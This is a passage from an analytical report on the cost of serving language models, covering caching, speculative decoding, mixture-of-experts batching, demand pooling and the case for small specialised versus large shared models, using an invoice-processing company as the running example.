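Operators can also process input on one group of GPUs and generate output on another, copying the KV cache from the first to the second. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested recent hardware on recorded coding-agent sessions, and NVIDIA's most competitive systems for DeepSeek V4 Pro all split the work this way. Chips may specialise too. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) cites NVIDIA's Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long inputs, as an early example.

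### Prompt caching

Many requests begin with text that the GPU has already processed. An agent sends its whole history at every step, and a company may attach the same instructions to every document. With prompt caching, the operator keeps the KV cache for the repeated beginning, so the GPU processes only what comes after it.

This greatly reduces the processing that agents need. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro tests by Quilici and colleagues, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. A server of B300 GPUs running 384 sessions at once found 91% of the input in its GPU memory and another 1.4% in ordinary memory. At that rate, the server would process only about 6,700 of the 88,000 input tokens in a median request.

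The savings depend on having room for the caches. The B300 has only 50% more memory than the older B200, but it held about 43 million cached tokens to the B200's 22 million because the model's weights take up the same space on both. With 196 sessions, the B200 server read only 73% of its input from GPU memory and nearly 20% from ordinary memory. Requests must also reach the GPU that holds their cache. In one test of MiniMax M3, another open-weight model, the software split the cache into four private parts, and sessions that returned to the wrong part had to start again. As a result, it reused only 28.8% of the input, although 96% was reusable.

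Caching saves less on invoices, because each document is new and only the instructions repeat. But it makes long instructions cheap. A company can give a general model several pages of rules and examples with every invoice, so it has less reason to train a small model to follow them.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small model draft the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single step. Each drafted token is accepted with probability min(1, P/Q), where P and Q are the probabilities that the large and small models gave to that token. At the first rejection, the large model discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement token from a corrected distribution. The output therefore has exactly the same distribution as if the large model had generated it alone.

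If the large model accepts each token with probability α and the small model drafts γ tokens at a time, the average number of tokens gained per step is

(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

With α at 0.8 and four drafted tokens, this comes to 2.95, so the large model reads its weights once for about every three tokens instead of once per token. It still does the arithmetic for all four drafted tokens, so it does some extra work. The method has no benefit once batches are large enough that arithmetic is the limit.

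Erdil measured acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 for pairs of Llama models, depending on the text. At a rate of 0.8, drafting with Llama 3 8B raises the speed of Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95 tokens a second at almost the same cost. Epoch AI estimates that current methods triple the speed of generating text at a given batch size. Drafting doesn't speed up input processing, so total throughput rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

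### Active parameters

In Erdil's formula, a mixture-of-experts model uses only its active parameters in the arithmetic for each token, but processing a large batch requires reading nearly all its weights from memory.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about 13 billion active parameters, so it needs about half as much arithmetic per token as the dense Qwen 3.8 27B, which has a tenth as many total parameters. The table shows GPU time per million output tokens on one GB300 GPU, with both models stored at 4 bits and the KV cache left out.

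| Requests at once | Qwen 3.8 27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,688 seconds | 813 seconds |
| 469 | 3.6 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 4,930 | 3.6 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 10,240 | 3.6 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

V4-Flash uses only its active experts for a single request, so it is about twice as fast as Qwen for one user if the GPU can hold all its weights. At 469 simultaneous requests, Qwen reaches its minimum time per token, while V4-Flash takes ten times as long because the GPU reads ten times as many weights. V4-Flash matches Qwen at about 4,900 requests and reaches its own minimum at about 10,000. With longer texts, it would catch up at fewer requests because its cache is much smaller.

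A company that processes a million invoices a month, arriving evenly, has fewer than one in progress on average. It cannot get close to these batch sizes, but a provider that pools the traffic of thousands of customers can. Processing input efficiently takes much less traffic, because every token of a document counts towards the batch. Seven documents of 1,500 tokens each are enough to bring V4-Flash close to its minimum cost per input token.

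Erdil's estimates also show that speed can cancel the advantage. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active, so its minimum arithmetic cost per token is about half that of Llama 3 70B. But at a little over 100 tokens a second for each user, Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3 costs $1.10 per million tokens and Llama costs $0.27. To reach that speed, DeepSeek-V3 runs on 54 GPUs with only 247 requests at a time, though it would need more than 5,000 to keep the arithmetic units busy.

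### Checking the estimates

Erdil compared the predictions with speeds and prices from 2024. Fireworks, the fastest provider on NVIDIA hardware, served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second for $0.20 per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second for $0.90. Both speeds were within roughly a factor of two of the maximum that the simpler calculation allowed, and the prices were less than twice the cost of the GPUs. The prices were still 22 and 11 times the floors, mainly because Fireworks served the models so fast.

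Fireworks charged 4.5 times as much for a model with almost nine times as many parameters. A company that compares only the cost floors would therefore overestimate the saving from the smaller model, at least if it needs fast answers.

The full calculation, which includes network delays, initially gave a lower speed for Llama 3 70B than the leading provider's, even with 8-bit weights. Adding speculative decoding closed the gap, which suggests that the provider was using it or something like it.

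Epoch AI tested a similar calculation on 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design as K2.6, and found that it overestimated performance by a factor of five on average. In the best fit, the GPUs sustained 65% of their listed arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The arithmetic figure is close to Erdil's 70%, but the memory figure is far below his 75%, although it also includes the time GPUs spend communicating, which Erdil counts separately.

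With these corrections, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 when requests have 8,000 input tokens. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $0.10 per million output tokens, including the cost of reading the input. Moonshot AI, which makes the model, charged $4.00 per million output tokens and billed input separately, and Epoch AI guesses that it was selling close to cost. Longer requests could explain much of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that all the world's Blackwell GPUs could produce 20 billion tokens a second at 8,000 input tokens per request but only 500 million, 40 times fewer, at 128,000.

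Newer hardware has greatly reduced measured costs. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 gave 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 on Qwen3.5 397B, a large open-weight model. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) report in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that Google's TPUv7 chip does up to 50% better than the B300 on the same model, though they tested single requests instead of agent sessions.

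NVIDIA claims a larger saving, with tokens from a Rubin rack costing up to 35 times less than tokens from a GB300 rack on coding agents (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). A Rubin GPU reads its memory less than three times as fast as a GB300, so the 35-fold figure probably comes from a speed per user that the older rack can barely reach. An operator that runs full batches at a low speed per user should expect a smaller saving.

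Over a longer period, Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, mostly when a new generation of chips took over. The gain for agents has been larger. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Li describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Using this index, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

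Tokens may not get cheaper even if hardware does. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply a little over threefold, though it called its demand figures highly uncertain. If demand outgrows supply, Epoch expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly enough to soon match today's best models.

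## The case for small specialised models

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Peter Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that companies should move much of their automated work to small models whatever happens to token prices. Most AI agents send every request to one large general model through an API, but they say many of these requests are too simple and repetitive to need it.

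### The position

The paper defines a small model as one that runs well on a consumer device, and sets no fixed parameter limit because any number would go out of date. A 32 GB consumer graphics card can now hold Qwen 3.8 27B at 4 bits, so the definition arguably covers models nearly three times the paper's 2025 threshold of 10 billion parameters.

Belcak and colleagues argue that small models are powerful enough for the language work in agents, more practical to operate there than large models, and "necessarily more economical" for the vast majority of calls because they are smaller. In their proposal, an agent would use small models by default and call a large one for open-ended conversation or general reasoning. They estimate that specialised small models could reliably handle 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents.

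NVIDIA sells GPUs to data centres and consumers, and several of the paper's examples are NVIDIA products, but it is unclear whether wider use of small models would increase the company's sales. It would sell more chips if many companies each bought their own, but fewer if smaller models reduced total computing. The authors state that the views are their own, and NVIDIA promises on its page for the paper to publish critiques that readers send in.

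### The arguments

The paper first argues that small models have improved quickly. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and code while running about 15 times faster. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling, which means writing requests that other software can carry out.

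Newer general models have replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but that matters less for a task that stays the same. If a large model from 2023 read invoices well enough, a small model that now matches it will too.

The next argument is that agents use only a small part of a general model's abilities, because detailed prompts and a short list of tools limit the model to a few kinds of request. An invoice agent never needs to write fiction or discuss history, so a small model tuned on its prompts should be enough.

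Fixed output formats are another reason to specialise. The code that receives a model's answer usually requires one exact layout, such as a record with four named fields. General models have learned many layouts and occasionally use the wrong one, which can break that code. A developer can instead train a small model on a single layout.

But a developer can do the same with a large open-weight model. Anyone who runs the model can also block outputs that break the rules, such as illegal chess moves in O'Reilly's example. A customer of a closed model has only the controls that the provider's API offers. The format argument therefore favours a model that the company controls, whatever its size.

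Each call an agent makes produces a prompt and an answer, which the developer can save as a training example. These examples are useful for specialising a model of any size.

The other two arguments do depend on size. According to the paper, fine-tuning a small model takes a few GPU-hours, so a developer can add a behaviour or correct a fault overnight. A company could then keep several specialised models and adjust each one when a format or a local regulation changes. Small models can also run offline on consumer graphics cards, so a company can keep its data on its own machines.

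Most agents still use large general models, even though these arguments favour small ones. Belcak and colleagues mostly blame inertia. Investors have put large sums into central data centres, and developers of small models still aim for the same general benchmarks as developers of large ones. Small models also get less publicity.

### The basis of the cost figure

The paper states that serving a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less latency, energy and arithmetic than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. It gives no figure in dollars. The ratio was not measured for the paper, which cites a survey of small models by Subramanian, Elango and Gungor, and three web articles.

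Most of the range follows from model size alone, since 70 billion parameters is 10 times 7 billion and 175 billion is 25 times, and the arithmetic per token in dense models differs by the same factors. A company that uses the figure to estimate its own bill has to assume that the large model is dense, that both models run in full batches, and that they need the same number of tokens and succeed equally often.

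Many large models are now mixtures of experts. Kimi K3 has 15 times as many active parameters as a dense 7-billion-parameter model, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash has less than twice as many. The claimed latency difference looks too high even for dense models, because by Erdil's square-root rule a model 10 to 25 times as large takes only about 3 to 5 times as long per token. Prices may also differ less than sizes, as Fireworks' prices for the two Llama 3 models did.

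A small model can also use more tokens. The paper suggests that it can make up for weaker ability by reasoning for longer, but if it writes three times as many tokens, a tenfold saving per token shrinks to about threefold overall. The paper accepts that specialised models may be harder to keep in constant use, and leaves open whether the economies of scale of a large shared model outweigh the saving.

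In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), agents running on Qwen 3.6 27B or Gemma 4 31B cost roughly a tenth as much per task as agents running on leading commercial models, but completed fewer tasks. Both are general models, used without extra training. A company that can accept more failures can therefore save about this much by choosing a smaller model, without specialising it.

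### Moving an agent to small models

The paper gives a six-step procedure for converting an agent that already runs on a large model:

1. Log every model call except those that talk directly to a person. Record the prompt, the answer and any tool calls, encrypt the logs and remove users' identities.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples, then remove personal and confidential data. Software can mask much of it and paraphrase sensitive documents.
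3. Use a clustering algorithm to group similar calls. Each group, such as extracting data or summarising one type of document, is a candidate task for a specialised model.
4. Choose one or more small models for each task, based on their abilities, benchmark scores, licences and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each model on the examples for its task, or distil the large model into it.
6. Retrain the small models and the router from time to time on new logs.

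The invoice company would use its logs instead of labelling examples by hand. At the $2 a label that Patel and colleagues assumed, 10,000 to 100,000 labels would cost $20,000 to $200,000. But the logged answers include the large model's mistakes, and the small model would learn those too. The authors suggest filtering the examples by whether the whole job succeeded, but this removes only the mistakes that somebody notices.

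The procedure does not explicitly include testing the small model against the large one on calls kept out of training. A company should add this test before it switches, and include documents unlike the training data, because such documents exposed the date fault in Patel and colleagues' cheque model.

The procedure also requires the company to have used a large model for long enough to collect the logs. This fits the view of Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla, reported in O'Reilly's article, that general models make particular sense early on, while a company is still working out what it needs.

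### Specialised models that compete with larger ones

The evidence is strongest for reading documents. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained small models to transcribe scanned pages in Brazilian Portuguese and tested them on 496 pages that included handwriting and legal documents. The score averages two measures of similarity to the correct text, and 1 is perfect. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.925 and their 3-billion-parameter model 0.911, compared with 0.833 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.820 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.750 for GPT-5.4. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may be smaller now.

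Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 52 times as much per page as the smaller model. That compares a commercial list price with GPU rent, which the paper acknowledges may be unfair to the provider. On a faster GPU, the larger of the paper's two models cost $788 per million pages. These figures assume that the GPU is always busy.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general model, scored 0.839 on the same pages without tuning, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6. So either this task doesn't need a large model, or the score partly depends on things like text order, which a model can get wrong while reading every word correctly. The paper comes from Dharma-AI, which built both the specialised models and the benchmark.

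Specialising in the wrong thing didn't help. Two models made for reading documents, DeepSeek-OCR and GLM-OCR, scored 0.196 and 0.710. Cardoso and colleagues point out that such models can do badly on languages that were rare in their training data.

Small models also sometimes get stuck repeating the same words until they reach the output limit. An untuned Gemma 3 4B did this on 34% of pages, while the two finished DharmaOCR models did it on 0.4% or fewer. A stuck request takes up memory and slows the others. The DharmaOCR paper estimates that without such requests, an untuned 7-billion-parameter model would have finished three sets of documents 4%, 10% and 42% sooner. The "10 to 30 times" figure doesn't account for this slowdown.

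The Docling models are even smaller and do similar work. O'Reilly recommends them as a fast way to get text out of a PDF without sending 100 pages to an expensive model, but gives no accuracy scores. The recommendation is therefore better evidence of low cost than of accuracy comparable to a large model's.

In *Terminus-4B*, Garg, Nitin and Huang trained a 4-billion-parameter model to run commands such as builds and tests for a larger coding agent. The small model reads the long logs and reports back, so the logs stay out of the main agent's context. This cut the main agent's token use by up to about 30% compared with an agent working alone, with no loss of performance on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, or on Microsoft's own C# benchmark.

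Some of that saving comes from delegating the logs at all, and a helper of any size would produce that part. The evidence for using a small one is that Terminus-4B often did better in this role than Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. Garg and colleagues work at Microsoft, which sells coding assistants and would benefit from cheaper helpers, and one of the two named benchmarks is internal.

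The results for web research are mixed. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to search the web and read pages, first on examples from a 30-billion-parameter model and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, the small model scored 71.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.2%. On Xbench-DeepSearch, the scores were 78.0% and 66.0%.

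LiteResearcher beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three of the seven tests that have scores for both models, and lost on the other four. It lost to GPT-5 on five of six shared tests and won the sixth by 0.2 points. Both commercial models are from 2025 and have newer successors.

*Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest advantage for a small specialised model but is the weakest evidence among these studies. The abstract describes a model trained for document summaries, question answering and structured data, but the results cover only tool calling. The team fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model from 2022, on 187,542 examples from the ToolBench dataset. It passed 77.55% of 1,100 ToolBench test queries, while ChatGPT passed 26.00% and a version of Claude passed 2.73%.

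The small model had learned ToolBench's particular format, and the authors warn that its training data closely matched the test. ChatGPT also judged the solutions without requiring live calls to the tools, so a plausible-looking solution might pass even if its calls would have failed. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) found that pass rates on ToolBench depend heavily on which GPT version does the judging.

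The baselines are also very old. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025) reports average scores of 25.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 54.0 for Claude Sonnet 4 on a different tool-use test. Anthropic has replaced Claude Sonnet 4 several times since. Jhandi and colleagues work at Amazon Web Services, which rents out the kind of server they trained on. One of them, Shreyas Subramanian, also co-wrote the survey that Belcak and colleagues cite for their cost figure.

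### Specialisation and size

Most of these tests compare a small model trained for the task with a large one that was not, so they cannot show how much the large model would gain from the same training. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) comes closer because it applies one training method to models of two sizes. It reports that on software engineering tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.9 and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 63.5.

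The table shows this result alongside those for documents and web research. The larger specialist in the web research rows is Tongyi DeepResearch, which supplied LiteResearcher's first training examples. BrowseComp is a set of questions that often require reading more than 20 web pages.

| Task | Small specialist | Larger specialist | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese documents | 3B: 0.911 | 7B: 0.925 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.833 |
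| Web research, GAIA | 4B: 71.3% | 30B: 70.9% | GPT-5: 76.4% |
| Web research, BrowseComp | 4B: 27.5% | 30B: 43.4% | GPT-5: 54.9% |
| Software engineering | 4B: 38.9 | 30B: 63.5 | Gemini 3 Pro: 74.2 |

Model size makes little difference on the documents and on GAIA, but it matters a lot on BrowseComp and software engineering, where the model has to keep track of a long chain of steps. LiteResearcher often ran out of context on BrowseComp, where it scored 27.5% with a second model summarising earlier steps and 20.3% without one.

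The BrowseComp result also weakens the argument from narrow use. LiteResearcher's interface is about as narrow as an agent's can be, since it can only search and open pages, but the questions are still hard. Similarly, the 8-billion-parameter models in *Terminal-World* (2026) are trained for terminal work, yet they complete fewer than one in six Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks on the first attempt.

Belcak and colleagues answer the objection that larger models are simply better partly by arguing that a small model can be given more computation per answer. But in *SWE-TRACE*, extra computation when answering widened the gap between the models, raising the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 1.8 points and the 30-billion one's by 7.7.

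Another argument for small models is that agents break complex problems into simple subtasks. Terminus-4B supports this, but in that study a large model plans the work, hands out the subtasks, and still uses at least 70% of the tokens it would use alone.

A larger specialist model need not require much more computation than a small one. The 30-billion-parameter model in *SWE-TRACE* is a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters, fewer than the dense 4-billion-parameter model has. Its weights take over seven times the memory, but at 4 bits they fill only 15 GB, which fits on a consumer graphics card. For harder narrow tasks, a company might do better to specialise a model of this kind than the smallest one available.

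The estimate of a few GPU-hours for tuning applies to simpler methods, which do not always work. Cardoso and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in reading documents scored 0.926 when they trained only a LoRA adapter and 0.928 with full fine-tuning. But a 3-billion-parameter document model scored 0.810 with an adapter and 0.917 with full fine-tuning. For their later training stage, they used eight data-centre GPUs to generate and grade examples and four to train.

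Qu and colleagues trained a model that made 73.2 million searches and page visits during reinforcement learning. These would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 through commercial services. The team avoided this cost by building its own search engine over a local copy of about 32 million web pages.

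## The case for one large shared model

A company that sends its work to a general model through an API pays none of these training costs, rents no GPUs and spends less staff time on the model. It can also change what it asks for at any time. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues discuss two other arguments for a shared model. They dispute the first, that a larger model does better at any language task, but write that "the jury is still out" on the second, that central providers' scale makes their tokens cheaper.

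### Pooling demand

*Surprising Scalability of Multitenancy* (Brooker, 2023) explains why cloud services benefit from many customers. The operator needs enough machines for the busiest moments, so cost depends on peak traffic, but the value to customers depends on average traffic. Mixing many unrelated customers brings the peak closer to the average.

Suppose 100 companies each have enough work to fill one GPU for 10% of the time, at unrelated times. If each runs its own model, they need 100 GPUs, which are idle 90% of the time. If they all use the same model, they need 10 GPUs on average. The number varies, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, so 16 GPUs are enough about 98% of the time, and some requests have to wait during the other 2%. The shared GPUs are busy more than 60% of the time.

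Weinman, who coined the term "cloudonomics", points out that pooling n independent demands of similar size and variability cuts the relative variation to 1/√n of a single demand's, because the total grows with n but its standard deviation grows only with √n. Pooling 100 demands removes 90% of the relative variation, and pooling 400 removes 95%. A mid-sized provider gets almost all of the benefit, so pooling is a reason to share a model but not necessarily to use the biggest provider.

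Private models are idle much of the time. *C2CServe* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) analysed three weeks of traffic to 89 models at Alibaba and found that the median active model received no requests in 96% of the hours. One model's peak often fell in another's quiet period. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li et al., 2025) found that the least popular 94% of 779 models on Alibaba's platform received 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. Each of those GPUs handled fewer than 0.2 requests a second, and the team estimates that it could have handled over ten times as many if all the requests had been for one model.

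Real customers are not independent, though. Brooker warns that customers in the same industry can behave like a single customer. Accounting departments, for example, are all busy at the end of the month. If the 100 companies all worked during the same 10% of the time, they would need 100 GPUs even if they shared them.

A few customers can also dominate a shared model. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 29 of the 2,412 clients of one general model at Alibaba sent 90% of its requests, so demand was pooled across far fewer customers than the total suggests. Traffic to the platform's models peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning. Requests to DeepSeek-R1 were less concentrated, with the top 10 of 25,913 clients sending half of them, and its traffic was much steadier from minute to minute.

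*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) studied 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models, more than half of them private. Most models had uneven traffic, and the popular ones were not necessarily steadier, perhaps because many of them also depended on a few heavy users. Bimpikis and Markakis, who study how businesses pool inventory, show that pooling saves less when extreme peaks in demand are more likely, so the 1/√n rule describes a best case.

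Supporters of specialised models reply that companies can share GPUs without sharing a model. The simplest way is to load a model when a request arrives and replace it when the request is finished. But language models take many seconds to answer, so even rarely used models are often in the middle of something. If requests arrive at random, the chance that a model is busy at a given moment is

1 − e^(−λT)

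where λ is the number of requests per second and T is the time each one takes. In Alibaba's data, the less popular models received 0.037 requests a second and took about 17 seconds for each, so nearly half of them were busy at any moment. A hundred such models would occupy almost 50 GPUs to handle 3.7 requests a second in total, which a single model could handle on one or two.

The Aegaeon system improves on this by switching models between tokens, without waiting for a request to finish. Alibaba used it for 47 models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and cut the number of GPUs from 1,192 to 213. Average GPU utilisation rose from between 13% and 34% to 48%, and the team saw no service failures during the 70 hours it monitored. So most of the waste came from giving each model its own GPUs, and better software can avoid much of it. A shared model still has one advantage over this software,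 because it can process in one batch requests that would otherwise go to different models.

Pooling also works for smaller general models. Of the three general models in the ServeGen data, the 72-billion-parameter model received 2.1 billion requests in a month, the 14-billion-parameter model received 767 million, and the 310-billion-parameter model received only 240 million. The invoice company could share a cheap general model with thousands of others and get the benefit of pooling without paying for the largest model.

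### Quality on unusual inputs

The main evidence that a larger model beats a smaller one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks, comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its size and training data grow. Some researchers also think that large models have a "semantic hub", an internal representation of meaning shared across languages and kinds of input. If small models lack the capacity to form one, they will transfer less of what they know to unfamiliar cases.

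Belcak and colleagues reply that scaling studies usually compare models of one design, although small models may work better with a different design. These studies also leave out fine-tuning, which can make a small model as reliable as a company needs. Belcak and colleagues also say that the semantic hub helps mainly with complex inputs, whereas agents split complex problems into simple steps.

The reply about fine-tuning is strong when the task has a clear standard. A company that needs 98% of its invoices read correctly gains little from a model that reads 99%. But a company can fine-tune a large model too, and in *SWE-TRACE*, which gave both sizes the same training, the larger model stayed well ahead. The reply about simple steps is weaker, because splitting up a job does not change the documents the model has to read. Reading the date on an invoice is a simple step, but the invoice may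 still be in Polish with a handwritten correction.

Ordinary tests can miss this problem. Suppose 2% of invoices are unusual, and a small specialised model reads 60% of those correctly while a large general model reads 95%. Across all invoices, the difference is 0.7 percentage points. A test set of 750 documents would contain about 15 unusual ones, too few to measure the gap reliably. At a million invoices a month, the small model would make 7,000 more errors than the large one. Correcting them at $0.50 each would cost $3,500, which the company can compare with what it saves on tokens. It could also send unusual invoices to the large model if it can identify them, but Rajendran's router could not tell in advance which invoices the cheaper model would misread.

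A small model can beat a large one when a task has many similar categories and plenty of labelled examples. In Oumi's *How much money are you throwing away on Anthropic and OpenAI models?*, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to sort customers' banking questions, was 6.3% more accurate than GPT-5.4 and 8.4% more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6. Oumi sells a fine-tuning platform, and both general models now have successors. The small model may also have learned how the people who labelled this dataset separate similar categories, which a general model would have to guess. Learning those distinctions is still useful to a bank that wants its questions sorted in its own way.

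### Staff time

Someone has to collect the data, train the specialised model, put it on a server, watch for faults and fix them. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that calculations of running costs often leave this work out. At low volume, it matters more than the cost of tokens. If the invoice company has 10,000 invoices a month instead of a million, GPT-6 Astra costs it $190 a month. Patel and colleagues priced engineering at $150 an hour, so two hours of work a month on a specialised model would cost $300.

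In *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*, Andrew Ng advises teams to try simpler methods before fine-tuning, such as very long prompts, prompts that contain worked examples, and workflows that split a task into several model calls. If the model lacks some knowledge, such as a company's own policies, he finds it much simpler to look up the relevant text and add it to the prompt than to fine-tune. He estimates, from impression rather than a survey, that perhaps 75% of the teams he sees fine-tuning could get good results with simpler techniques, and he knows no better way than fine-tuning for the other 25%.

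Ng describes several cases where fine-tuning does pay:

- A customer service chatbot makes the right request to other software 95% of the time, the company needs 99%, and better prompts no longer help.
- The rule is hard to write down, such as when to pass a frustrated customer to a manager and when to just give a refund.
- The model has to write in one person's style. Ng's own team fine-tuned a model to sound like him.
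- A large model does the job well, but is too slow or expensive as use grows. In his experience, it is more often too slow.

He has seen good results with 100 examples or fewer, far below the 10,000 to 100,000 that Belcak and colleagues suggest. Getting enough data may therefore be less of an obstacle than deploying and maintaining the model.

Published figures for running a model privately vary widely, mostly because the companies they describe have very different API bills. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) estimates that a company spending less than about $10,000 a month on APIs would need 34 months to recover the cost of running a 70-billion-parameter model itself, even under optimistic assumptions. For a company that spends $10,000 to $50,000 a month, the blog recommends moving only bulk work such as sorting and extraction to a model with 7 to 13 billion parameters. One H100 running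 a 13-billion-parameter model would cost $1,500 to $5,000 a month including staff, and the move would typically cut the total bill by 40% to 70%.

Valletta Software reports a much faster payback for a European insurance group that handles about 42,000 requests a day. The group runs Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized general model, on two GPUs. The hardware cost €38,500 and running it costs €1,030 a month, compared with €10,900 for an API, so it paid for itself in 3.9 months. The running cost looks too low to include much staff time, but even with €5,000 a month added for staff, the payback period would be about eight months. With an API bill of €2,000 a month, the same hardware would take 40 months to pay off even with no staff cost. Valletta Software says that running a model privately rarely pays off when the API bill is below that level.

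Larger models need much more expensive hardware. Modular lists an Amazon server with eight H100s at about $34,900 a month in October 2026. That is almost $6 per GPU-hour, three times the rate in Erdil's calculations. Patil's *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive* warns that the cost per token can be many times the estimate if the GPUs are often idle.

The best reply is that a company can specialise a model without running it itself. O'Reilly describes services that fine-tune a model on examples the customer uploads, then load the resulting LoRA adapter onto a base model they already run for other customers. The customer rents no GPUs and still benefits from pooling, but has to prepare the examples and check the results. Belcak and colleagues also cite analyses showing that the cost of setting up servers is falling.

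A company with several tasks can also spread its fixed costs across them. The consultancy ML6 says the most common mistake is to consider one model at a time. It advises an industrial firm with €200 million in revenue and a single internal chatbot against running a 70-billion-parameter model to save on token costs. An insurer with €1 billion in revenue, several busy document workflows and strict data policies might reasonably choose to run one.

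### Changing the task

Suppose the invoice company starts extracting a fifth field, the tax number. With a general model, somebody adds a line to the prompt and tests it on a few hundred invoices. With a specialised model, somebody also has to add the tax number to the training examples and retrain the model. The training may be quick, but labelling 3,000 invoices again at $2 each would cost $6,000. A general model could do the labelling for less, though staff would need to check a sample.

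A company using a general model can write a prompt for a new task the same day. O'Reilly says convenience is often the strongest argument for a general model, which will be good enough for most tasks. Convenience matters most early on, as Krikorian noted, because experimenting with the most capable model can show a company what it needs. A specialised model trained at that stage might learn the wrong task. The advantage shrinks once the company knows exactly what it wants.

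A company that uses prompts can also change models easily, and many customers seem to do so. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 dominated the early months, but newer models such as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 took over much of their traffic within the year. The share going to less popular models also grew, so customers there did not settle on a single large model. The platform hosts open-weight models and lets users deploy their own, so it probably attracts people who like variety.

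### Evidence that would decide between them

Nixon and colleagues have published their full year of traffic, with the time, model and user for each request. Researchers could use it to calculate how many GPUs the 5,252 private models would need if run separately, how many they would need with software like Aegaeon, and how many one shared model would need for the same work. That would test the pooling argument on real customers, including those whose demand peaks at the same time. The results would not show how busy OpenAI's or Anthropic's GPUs are, since those companies do not publish that data.

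To test whether a large model gives better results, researchers would have to fine-tune a small and a large model on the same examples and compare both with a prompted general model. The test documents should arrive after training and include several hundred unusual ones. If the small model did as well as the others on the unusual documents, the quality argument for a large model would fail for that task.

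Estimating the staff costs of specialised models requires records of the hours teams spend on them over a year or more, including teams that gave up. Companies that sell hosting or fine-tuning mostly publish their successes.

A company can measure the value of flexibility from its own records by counting how often staff changed the prompt in the past six months and how many of those changes would have required new training examples.

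## The case for having a general model write a program once

With either a small specialised model or a large shared one, the invoice company runs a neural network for every invoice. Trooskens and colleagues propose using the network mainly at the start. Besides reading the four fields, the company has to find the supplier in its records, put the date in a standard format, compare the total with the purchase order and add a row to its accounts. Once somebody has worked out how to do this, including what should happen when the totals differ, an ordinary program can repeat it for a tiny fraction of a cent per invoice.

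Researchers call it compiling when a general model writes that program. The name comes from compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions once so that the computer does not have to interpret the code at every run.

### Earlier versions of the idea

FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, writes programs without a language model. A user with a column of names like "Smith, John" types "J. Smith" beside the first one. FlashFill searches for a short program that turns the input into that output, then runs it on the rest of the column.

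Text-to-SQL systems use a language model to translate a question, such as which suppliers raised their prices this year, into SQL, the standard database query language. The database then runs the query over all its rows, so the model doesn't have to read them.

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), Cai, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write a Python function from a few worked examples and test it, then had the cheaper GPT-3.5 apply the function to new cases. This did about as well as using GPT-4 throughout and cost less, but GPT-3.5 still had to run for every case to turn the question into inputs for the function.

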